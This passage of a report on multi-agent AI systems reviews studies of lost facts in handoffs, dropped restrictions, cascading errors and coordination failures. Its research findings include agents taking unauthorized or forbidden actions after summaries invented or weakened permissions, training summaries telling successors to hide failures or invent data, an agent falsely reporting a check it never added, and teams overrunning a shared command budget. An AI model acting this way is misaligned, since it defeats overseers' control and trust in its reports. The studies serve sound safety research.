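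*Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (Eldenk and Çetin, 2025) follows one system before, during and after a split. Eldenk and Çetin analyzed 107 incidents between June 2020 and February 2025 at their employer, Carbon Health, a healthcare company with about 100 clinics in the United States and more than a million patients. In mid-2021, when its monolith had become slow to build and hard to scale, the company began moving features into microservices. It created more than 20 of them in two years.

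Eldenk and Çetin sorted the incidents into ten categories by cause, and an incident could belong to more than one. The table shows seven of the categories and the total for all ten. It leaves out the first two months of 2025, when there were hardly any incidents.

| Cause | 2020 (from June) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 2 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Over-fetching (loading too much data) | 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
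| Refactoring (reorganizing or moving code) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 0 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Build and deployment | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Frameworks and libraries | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaking changes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All ten categories | 7 | 39 | 74 | 28 | 17 |

At first the failures seem to have moved. Database incidents fell from 14 in 2021 to 9 in 2022, while refactoring incidents rose from 0 to 13 and infrastructure incidents from 4 to 11. The total nearly doubled in 2022, when the company did most of the splitting. After that almost every category declined, and by 2023 the total was below its 2021 level.

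Some of the failures Eldenk and Çetin describe were performance problems that moved from the database to the application. Many of the database incidents came from inefficient queries that developers had written when the company had only a few clinics. To prepare for the split, developers stopped writing queries that combined tables from different areas of the business and combined the data in the application's code instead. The application then loaded more data than it needed and ran short of computing resources.

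Moving the data caused further trouble because most of the application's code relied on seeing changes immediately, but some of the new services used databases in which a change takes a while to become visible everywhere. The code failed when it looked for data that had not arrived yet. Teams also ran into the same problems with the new technology at different times because they worked independently. Eldenk and Çetin believe more contact between teams could have prevented some of the repeats.

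Central fixes helped. A common mistake was to run slow operations in a part of a service with only a few threads, the separate lines of work a program can carry on at once. When all those threads were waiting, the service stopped responding. The platform team changed the default so that code ran where many more threads were available, and the company has had no major incident of that kind since.

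### Other explanations for the decline

Carbon Health had about 10 developers in 2020, 100 at the peak in 2022 and 30 by 2025. More developers make more changes, and changes cause incidents. Incidents across the categories totaled 7 in the last seven months of 2020 and 74 in all of 2022, or about 0.7 per developer in both periods. This crude measure shows no surge in 2022, even without adjusting for the shorter 2020 period. Some of the later decline could also reflect a smaller staff.

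The pandemic also complicates the comparison. In 2021, the baseline year, the company was working mainly on vaccination and testing. Its systems were under heavy load, which probably raised the number of database incidents. Incident reports also became less detailed after 2024, which makes the most recent figures less reliable.

The split was also only partial. Most features and about three-quarters of the database tables are still in the monolith. If the whole system became more reliable, much of the improvement must have happened in the part the company didn't split.

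Eldenk and Çetin give most of the credit to a change inside the monolith. After moving a few features out, developers began to divide the remaining code into modules, each with a defined interface and private inner workings, much as Parnas had recommended. This helped them understand each area of the business and, as a result, write more efficient code.

Eldenk and Çetin therefore suggest that companies divide a monolith into modules before considering microservices. Their data can't show that this works better, because the two changes overlapped. The advice still has a practical advantage, because developers who draw a boundary in the wrong place inside one program can move it by editing code. Once each side runs separately with its own database, they may also have to move data. At Carbon Health, moving and testing the largest table took almost two months.

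### Temporary and lasting costs

At least some of the problems caused by splitting were temporary. Refactoring incidents, which come from moving code, became rarer as the company finished moving it. Incidents with frameworks and deployment also declined once engineers had learned the new technology and built standard tools for it. A study that ended in 2022 would have made the split look much worse than one that continued to 2024.

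The number of breaking changes stayed roughly constant, with 4 incidents in 2021, 4 in 2022, 3 in 2023 and 4 in 2024. A breaking change accidentally makes one part of the system, which includes the web and mobile apps, incompatible with another. This category is the closest to an interface failure, and its share of all incidents rose from about 10% in 2021 to 24% in 2024 because the other categories shrank. Eldenk and Çetin could not link it to the split, and it existed before the split began. The numbers are very small, but they are some evidence that incompatibility persists in any system whose parts change separately, whereas many of the other problems fade with experience.

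AI developers may have to face the temporary problems more often. Carbon Health could learn once how its new databases and frameworks behaved and then benefit for years. A company that replaces the model behind its agents every few months, or regularly reorganizes which agent does what, may never reach a similar period of stability, so it can't count on failures declining as they did at Carbon Health.

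The share of failures that occur at interfaces can't show whether splitting a system made it safer. Suppose a monolith fails 100 times a year. If the split system has 40 failures a year inside its services and 10 between them, the total has halved. If it has 100 inside and 25 between them, the total has risen by a quarter. In both cases 20% of the failures occur at interfaces, the same share that Tang and colleagues found among cloud outages.

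In these studies, interface failures are common and sometimes severe, and they can persist even when each part works correctly. Some failures move when a system is restructured, as Carbon Health's performance problems did. But none of the studies compares a divided system with an undivided one under similar conditions, so they don't show that risk simply moves, with new failures at interfaces offsetting those removed elsewhere.

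Carbon Health's experience also suggests a cautious way to divide work among agents. The refund shop could start with one agent that has separate tools for finding charges, checking the refund rule and paying up to $200. Its engineers could then learn what information each step needs, including that deliveries matter, before they assign the steps to different agents. But the shop would give up least privilege, because the agent that reads customers' messages could also issue refunds.

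Services usually exchange data in formats that engineers can define exactly and software can check. If the shop later divided the work among several agents, much of what they sent each other would be prose. If a summary left out that the customer ordered two kettles, no format check could detect the omission.

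## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

Suppose the customer with the kettles had mentioned in her first message that one was a present for her sister. The intake agent's job is to work out what she wants, so it writes "Customer reports a duplicate $60 charge and requests a refund." This summary is accurate, but it leaves out the present, which was the only sign that she had bought two kettles. The payments agent sees only the summary and can't ask about the missing detail, because nothing in the summary suggests that there is one.

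Every summary leaves something out. When an intake agent summarizes a customer's message for a payments agent, it tends to keep what matters for its own task. It may omit facts that the refund rules depend on, because it may not have those rules. A single agent still has the customer's message in its context when it applies the refund rules, so it doesn't have to choose in advance which details to keep.

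### Facts that never reached the decision

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of loss in a simulated bank. The agents handle a customer's case in a live chat and must follow ten rules on verifying customers and preventing money laundering. They must escalate some cases and are forbidden to escalate others. Li and Wang wrote five scenarios and varied the people, countries and amounts to make 100 tasks. A small change, such as lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24%, can reverse the correct decision.

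One study compared a single agent, a pipeline of intake, research and decision agents, and an orchestrator whose subagents had limited tools. Each later agent in the pipeline saw only the previous agent's summary, and the orchestrator saw only its subagents' written reports. The agents were warned in their instructions that the recipient would see nothing else.

The constraint distance of a fact is the number of boundaries between the agent that discovers it and the agent that has to act on it. If the pipeline's intake agent learns something that the decision agent needs, the distance is 2. For a single agent, it is always 0. Fact attenuation occurs when an agent discovers a relevant fact but it is missing from at least one later handoff.

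The simulated bank logs every tool call and which agent made it, so the results don't depend on the agents' reports of what they did. Software then replays the calls on a fresh copy of the bank's data and checks each one against the data as it stood when the call was made. This would catch an agent that opened an account before running the required check, even though the final records would look complete.

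The table shows how many of the discovered facts went missing at distance 2.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

Two of the scenarios require opposite decisions. In one, a company has a hidden owner, and the agents must identify that person, screen them and escalate. In the other, the customer shares a name with a politically exposed person, someone whose public position brings a higher risk of corruption. The customer's date of birth and nationality don't match that person's, so the rules forbid escalation. With Qwen2.5-32B and an orchestrator, the handoffs lost the hidden owner in 8 of the 10 cases where an agent had found the relevant facts, and the bank escalated too little. They lost the mismatch in 14 of 16 cases, and the bank escalated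 too much. Making the last agent more cautious would therefore reduce missed escalations but increase unnecessary ones.

The single agent's scores are zero by definition, because it has no boundary at which a fact could go missing. It can still discover a fact and fail to act on it, but this measure doesn't count that. Li and Wang ran 626 episodes, 596 of them in the main comparison. The agents completed the task, avoided critical violations and escalated correctly in only 8 of those 596, far too few to show which layout follows the rules best. In every combination of model and layout, at least 37 of the roughly 100 episodes ended before the agents had finished, apparently because they reached the 25-step limit.

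The loss rates are also less reliable than they look. All 26 facts that Qwen found under the orchestrator came from variants of the two mirrored scenarios, so the 85% figure covers only two kinds of situation. The software also checks whether a fact survived by looking for particular strings, such as "dob_mismatch", so it may have counted a summary that gave the same information in other words as a loss.

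Splitting the work also changed how often the agents found relevant facts. With Qwen, the pipeline and the orchestrator layouts each found them in 27 episodes, compared with 18 for the single agent. Li and Wang suggest that the orchestrator's instructions led to more targeted questions. With gpt-4.1-mini, the single agent found relevant facts in 34 episodes, compared with 25 for the pipeline and 16 for the orchestrator.

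Subtracting the losses in the table from the discoveries gives the number of facts that survived at distance 2. With Qwen, 16 survived under the single agent, 7 in the pipeline and 4 under the orchestrator. With gpt-4.1-mini, the corresponding figures were 27, 29 and 17. The orchestrator thus did worse with gpt-4.1-mini almost entirely because it found fewer facts, not because it lost them in handoffs.

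Every agent in the main comparison seems to have had all ten rules in its instructions, yet the summaries still left out facts those rules depended on, so lack of access to the rules can't fully explain Qwen's losses. Giving the intake agent a copy of the refund policy might therefore help less than the shop hopes.

### Facts that arrive without their restrictions

A handoff can also keep a fact but drop the limits on its use. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent summarizes a conversation for another. For example, the conversation might include the fact that someone can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, along with an instruction not to mention the appointment. They scored how well the summaries preserved such restrictions and the facts needed for the task, from 0 (missing) to 1 (word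 for word).

| Model | Restrictions, baseline | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

A larger flagship model did no better under the 25-word limit, scoring 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for facts. But the limit is severe, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.919 for restrictions when allowed 40 words. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models discard restrictions because they read them as background, but relabelling the restrictions as instructions made no consistent difference.

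The wording of the restriction strongly affected whether the next agent revealed private information. GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 2 of 48 tests when the handoff included it with an explicit restriction, and in all 48 when the researchers removed the restriction. In a further experiment, "use discretion" worked little better than no restriction, with 35 leaks in 48 tests, but a request to consider not disclosing the information cut leaks to 6.

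Splitting the work did not cause these leaks. A single GPT-5-mini agent with direct access to the information and its restrictions leaked in 20 of 48 tests, far more than the agent that received a clear handoff. A well-written handoff can therefore protect information better than no handoff, at least for weaker models. The flagship model leaked only once in 48 tests when it worked from the full conversation.

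Wang and colleagues also tried a structured handoff, in which each fact came with a list of permitted audiences. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek then leaked nothing in 48 tests each, and Qwen3 leaked 4 times. But the researchers had filled in the lists from the correct answers. When they made 10% of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek each leaked 4 times, and at 30% they leaked 11 and 15 times. In a working system, an agent would probably have to fill in the lists, and it could miss a restriction while doing that too.

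Sometimes a handoff still mentions a restriction, but the next agent doesn't treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs security approval before anyone sends it out. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions this but calls the approval a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

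In all 1,296 episodes of the experiment, the reviewer had correctly spotted the missing requirement. When the handoff passed the requirement on unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone else to handle, the next agent chose one 60.8% of the time.

These rates show how much harm a weakened handoff can do, but not how often agents would write one unprompted. Sun and colleagues set up conditions that weaken a requirement, such as a deadline or an existing plan. They also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. Results also differed greatly between models: across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned at length before answering, while GPT-5.4-mini never chose one.

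The researchers then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of them weakened. Without repairs, these handoffs led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added four fields giving an instruction to stop, the missing requirement, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. It fell to 1.6% when they left the handoffs unchanged but told the receiving agent to check for authorization.

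In a related test, adding only the missing requirement still left a forbidden-action rate of 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop eliminated forbidden actions. This suggests that, in the refund shop, "do not pay until someone confirms how many kettles we delivered" would work much better than "the customer may have bought two kettles".

### Notes written from notes

Long jobs may involve many handoffs, with each summary based on the one before. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) studied this with newer models, including gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.1-sol. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules that players discover by trying things out. Agents usually fail when they know nothing about a game but almost always succeed after reading a 300-character statement of its rules, so everything a player needs fits in a short note.

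In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models scored lower in the chain. Gpt-6-astra lost 19% of what the single agent had gained from experience, and gpt-5.6-luna lost 48%. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent after four rounds.

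Two more conditions help explain the loss. Let *M* be the average score, out of 5, of the single agent with its whole history, and *R* the score of the chain. *F* is the score when a new agent plays each round but can read the complete record of earlier rounds. *C* is the score when each agent plays from a 300-character note whose writer could read the complete record. Then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

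On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, the scores were *M* = 4.24, *F* = 4.29, *C* = 3.47 and *R* = 1.65, which gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record into a short note lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. These figures come from the games with the largest losses, but the pattern held across all 56 games, where access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

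Liu attributes this to rules that a player can work out only by comparing several rounds. An agent that sees a lamp blink once has no reason to mention it, so the next agent may see the lamp blink too but can't compare the two rounds. The agents were better at passing on conclusions than at reaching them. If one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

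Structuring the handoff didn't help in Liu's experiment. With a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.57 on the ten games, compared with 1.65 with ordinary notes. Longer ordinary notes, of 1,500 characters, raised the score to 3.83, probably because the writer had room for observations it couldn't yet explain. Structured handoffs worked in the other experiments, but there the researchers had supplied correct information. Liu's agents had to fill in the ledger themselves and couldn't record rules they hadn't discovered.

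Better models didn't eliminate the loss either. Gpt-6.1-sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two rounds, but it lost an average of 1.01 points on those it solved only after four rounds or never. The weaker models lost less on some of the hardest games because they had learned little to pass on. Gpt-4.1-mini's low losses in the simulated bank may therefore mean only that it could easily tell that those particular facts were important.

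These games are artificial, and their agents took turns doing the same job rather than working with different tools and permissions. Liu recommends storing the full record and showing it to whoever writes the next summary. In the refund shop, this would mean that the records agent reads the customer's original messages before reporting to the payments agent. That would expose another agent to text written by strangers, and the shop split the work partly to prevent such exposure.

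### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also add claims that the record doesn't support. When an agent's context fills up, it often writes a summary for itself and continues from that, a process called compaction. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked such summaries for permissions and restrictions that contradicted the record. In the main count on new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained an unsupported restriction. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers read only the summaries that software had flagged.

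In one case, a person approved renaming something and then withdrew the approval. The summary wrongly described his approval as conditional, and the agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced that sentence with neutral text, the agent made the change in none. Across two sets of such tests, the same edit reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined those results only after seeing them, and the reduction in a later set was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

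Both models are small, but OpenAI has seen similar problems, according to Chu. It said some summaries written during training included instructions for the successor to hide failures or invent missing data. It flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reported that better grading had since lowered the rate.

A false claim of permission is especially dangerous when one agent makes it and another acts on it. If the intake agent wrongly writes that a manager has approved a refund, the payments agent may have no record to check the statement against.

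### Errors that travel through messages

A false statement can become harder to recognize as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a researcher agent that reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and a writer agent attributes the increase to supply problems. A reviewer agent without access to the company's filings finds the report consistent and approves it.

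Experimenters planted 346 wrong figures in a pipeline of agents with four roles. Without the correct answers, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. In another experiment, software compared the agents' figures with reference values.

| Checks | Planted errors left in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| One, after the last agent | 58.4% |
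| One after each handoff | 16.2% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but timing was not the only difference. No agent remained to correct the errors that the final check detected, so that check had little chance of reducing the number of errors in the report. A system that sent the report back for correction might do much better.

The checks after each handoff also overlapped heavily. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the shop can run only one check, these results favour placing it right after the facts enter the system, while they are still easy to compare with a source.

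Handoffs can lose false statements as well as true ones. Even without any checks, almost 40% of the planted errors did not reach the final report.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors tended to shrink along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent revised the answer after reading the original question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy got slightly worse, falling from 0.789 to 0.769.

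Revision seems to have helped, but part of that improvement also seems to come from the order of the models. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, so a difference between models could look like an effect of revision. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when that model went first.

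They also followed unsupported claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. Deleting a claim lowers the error score but can also make the answer less informative. A single agent that could look up documents scored worse on unsupported claims (0.352) than the three-agent chains, but had higher factual accuracy (0.815).

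In the financial pipeline, each agent received only its predecessor's text, while agents in the other chains could look back at the original question and every earlier answer. That may be why errors were easier to correct in the other chains, but the two studies' results aren't directly comparable because one planted errors and the other counted those that arose naturally.

### When agents can answer each other

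If the payments agent could question the other agents, it might recover a fact that a summary had left out. The closest evidence comes from debates, in which several agents discuss the same question over several rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. The six categories were reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. As a test, people who had not seen the categories described the errors in 200 of these debates, and 98.1% of those errors fitted one of the six.

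The researchers also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table shows how often five of the categories appeared.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them. This is partly true by definition, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. Their more informative result is that reasoning errors were equally common in successful and unsuccessful groups.

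On six sets of questions, debate overturned a wrong initial majority about a third of the time and a correct one about 9% of the time. But a lone agent with the right answer usually failed to persuade the others, and increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures.

Letting the agents retrieve evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. These agents all worked on the same question, so the results may not apply to agents with separate roles and information.

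## Why do agents that each do their part produce work that does not fit together?

The parts may not fit together even when the handoffs lose no information. Suppose the refund shop asks two coding agents to write a program for tracking refunds. One saves the refunds in a list, in the sequence they arrive, while the other writes code that looks them up by order number. Either choice would work if both agents made it, but the program crashes when the shop combines the two halves.

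### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Its data set contains the traces, or complete logs, of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The INSEAD paper on organizations relied on the same runs.

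Six experts labeled 150 of the traces. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled traces on a larger scale, though its agreement with the experts was lower (0.77). The counts for the whole data set therefore depend largely on the model's labels.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first covers problems of system design, such as an agent disobeying the task's requirements or repeating a step. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one failing to ask for clarification or ignoring what another told it. The third covers problems of verification, such as an agent stopping too early or checking a result incorrectly.

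Published percentages for these groups differ partly because some are shares of failures and others are shares of runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% from an earlier version of MAST with a little over 200 traces. These are shares of all the failures found, so they add up to 100%. Shares of runs are higher because one run can contain several failures. For example, if ten runs contain 20 failures and six of the runs have one misalignment each, misalignment makes up 30% of the failures but affects 60% of the runs.

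Measuring the share of runs that contain each failure lets researchers compare failed runs with successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Step repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so it probably did less harm.

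The misalignment label is also broader than it sounds. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, set aside 258 of 423 runs with that label because the "other agent" was only a proxy that executed code. Of the 242 runs they then examined from other frameworks, only 39 clearly showed an agent overlooking what another agent knew, believed or was supposed to do, although their criteria were strict.

MAST may also fit some systems poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent has its own private context, as the refund shop's agents do. Other failures, such as an agent never discovering what another can do, are missing from MAST.

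The MAST runs used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so the failure frequencies may not hold for current models. Failure counts also can't show how a single agent would have done on the same tasks, which three experiments from 2026 tested.

### Two halves of one program

*The Specification Gap* tested a problem much like the refund program's. Each of its 51 tasks was to write a Python class, which bundles data with the functions that use it. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote half the functions without contact, and software pasted the halves together. The experimenter told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by a key. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class without either instruction.

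The table shows the average share of tests that the code passed as the specification lost detail.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 |
| Simplified, without naming data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 |
| Names and inputs of functions only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.3 |

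A more detailed specification helped the two agents. If the description named a particular list, both tended to use a list, but if it only described the purpose, each followed its own preference. The detail helped the single agent just as much, so it didn't narrow the gap between the pair and the single agent. The gap was similar for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The pair was at a disadvantage in this comparison because, unlike the single agent, it had conflicting instructions and couldn't see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. When all the agents could see the constructor in a further experiment, the average gap fell to 15.7 points. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the difficulty of coordination and argues that the conflicting instructions did not create it. But the pair still had those instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap would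 remain without them.

The losses thus came from missing information and from choices that the agents had no way to discuss. Adding an agent to merge the halves helped, but mainly when it had the full specification of what the class was supposed to do. With only the functions' names and inputs, its code passed 52.7% of the tests, and adding a report of the conflicts between the halves made no difference. With the full specification, its code passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent's. However, a merging agent with the full specification can rewrite whatever doesn't fit, which amounts to giving one agent the whole job again.

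### Coding agents that can talk

Agents that can message each other might settle such choices as they work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents each received a description of one new feature and a separate copy of the code. The features were compatible, but building them usually meant editing overlapping code. Software then merged the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

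Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent building one feature, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both. The paired agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages but did no better than pairs that couldn't communicate.

Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. One pair divided the lines cleanly and still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

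The researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't keep a promise. One agent reported that it had added a check at certain lines, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, so it had to trust the report. The remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, including unanswered questions.

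In most of the 50 runs, the agents had exchanged the relevant information but failed to integrate it with their own work or relied on claims they couldn't check. Fifty runs are too few for exact percentages. In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent also brought a new feature, some of that decline would have occurred even without more agents.

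### Puzzles that one agent can solve

In CooperBench, each agent in a pair began with less information than the single agent, because it saw only one feature's description. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated the effect of having information in pieces from the effect of having two agents. They used 32 types of puzzle, most of which a single agent can usually solve, and divided the facts so that neither half was enough. Two copies of the same model received one half each and could exchange messages up to 50 times. The collaboration tax is

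tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

where *s* is the average score, from 0 to 1. In another condition, a single agent received both halves, still in their separate forms, and had to combine them by itself. The table shows the averages for 11 models.

| Puzzles | One agent, complete facts | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
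| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Having to combine the halves lowered a single agent's score by at most 0.049. Splitting the same halves between two agents lowered the score by a further 0.103 to 0.273, which made up 80–86% of the total loss. This further loss averaged 28% of the solo score. Missing information can't explain most of it, because each pair had all the facts between them and plenty of opportunity to share them.

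Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of the conversation:

- **Unfounded claims.** On a street map, one agent swapped the rows and columns when it listed the walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list.
- **Unasked questions.** In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues, and neither asked for a fact it lacked. They got 1 of 12 answers right.
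- **Poor integration.** In a maze, two agents agreed on the first move and ended the conversation without ever combining their maps.
- **Unchecked acceptance.** In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall in one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

Two-thirds of the failed runs went wrong at more than one stage, so the loss in performance can't be divided neatly among the stages. A language model sorted the failures by stage, and it agreed only moderately with human experts on the last one.

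The researchers then told the agents to give a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recalculate the answer before accepting it. These instructions closed about 38% of the gap (±14 points). Without the instruction to recalculate, they closed only about 10%, but leaving out the instruction to combine facts made almost no difference. The most important instruction was recalculating for spatial puzzles, giving sources for relational puzzles, and asking questions for constraint puzzles.

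### When correct decisions have no correct combination

Better conversation can't solve every mismatch. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes two kinds of problem that can persist however well each agent reasons.

In the first, the agents' combined information doesn't determine what to do. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions when the world is in state *x*, and let Ω(*x*) be everything the agents observe in that state. Having observed *y*, they can be sure of acting validly only if

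⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*

In words, all the states that would look the same to the agents must have at least one valid action in common. Two $60 charges look the same to the refund shop's agents whether the shop charged twice for one kettle or sold two. If the only valid action is to pay the claim in the first case and to refuse it in the second, the two cases have no valid action in common, and further discussion among the agents can't change that. If *k* states look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy, even a random one, can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. The shop could meet the condition by letting its agents hold a claim until someone has asked the warehouse, because holding it would then be valid in both cases.

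The second problem can arise even when the agents have all the facts between them. In Heng's smallest example, three agents each control one value, *A*, *B* or *C*, and each pair of agents has a rule to check:

1. *A* = *B*
2. *B* = *C*
3. *A* ≠ *C*

Any two of the rules can be satisfied together, but all three cannot, because the first two make *A* equal to *C* and the third forbids that. If each pair checks only whether its own rule can be satisfied, all three checks pass despite the conflict.

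A theorem from database research shows that checking agents in pairs is always enough if the overlaps between their information form a tree, meaning there are no loops. If there is a loop, checking pairs may not be enough. A simple pipeline is a tree, and so is a team whose members share information only with an orchestrator that holds all of it.

Translation errors can also go unnoticed when agents convert a value through several forms and back. Suppose three agents record the length of the same beam. The first converts 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres, the second divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches, and the third converts that back to 1.016 metres. Each number looks plausible, but comparing the final length with the original 1 metre reveals the mistake.

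Agents can exceed a shared limit without any loop. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing. Each sees that it can afford to spend 6 and does so, for a total of 12. Both decisions were valid when the agents made them, but neither agent was responsible for the total.

### Giving the total an owner

Heng proposes two ways to make someone responsible for a shared limit. A ledger can check each expense against the current total and approve or refuse it, or the system can divide the budget into a separate quota for each agent. Quotas are simpler, but one agent can't use what another has left over.

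Heng tested both on a task for a planner, an executor and a verifier, all running gpt-6-sol. Together they could run 20 commands.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team can see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses commands after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Separate quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

The last two results follow almost directly from the design, since the software blocks the 21st command. The effect of showing the agents the total is more informative. It reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but most teams still exceeded the limit. Enforcing the limit didn't appear to reduce progress on the task, though five runs per arrangement are too few to rule out a modest effect. A single agent with a matched budget stayed within the limit in all five of its runs.

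An earlier version of the ledger had failed because it tracked a tally inside the task and didn't count the commands the teams ran, which numbered between 22 and 67. An owner can protect a limit only if it measures the quantity being limited.

In these tests the owner was ordinary software. A lead agent in that role might not have the same effect, because one that works from summaries can also miss information it needs, and the teams that overspent already had a planner and a verifier.

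Ownership can also mean monitoring work after an agent finishes it. In a simulation of customer support at a phone company, Heng secretly undid changes that agents had made. When actions were checked only as they happened, the agents averaged 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the job as done. When software tracked the completed changes and reported the reversal, the agents redid the work in all 15 runs. Because Heng caused the reversals, the results don't show how often they would happen in practice.

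### How far do stronger models close the gap?
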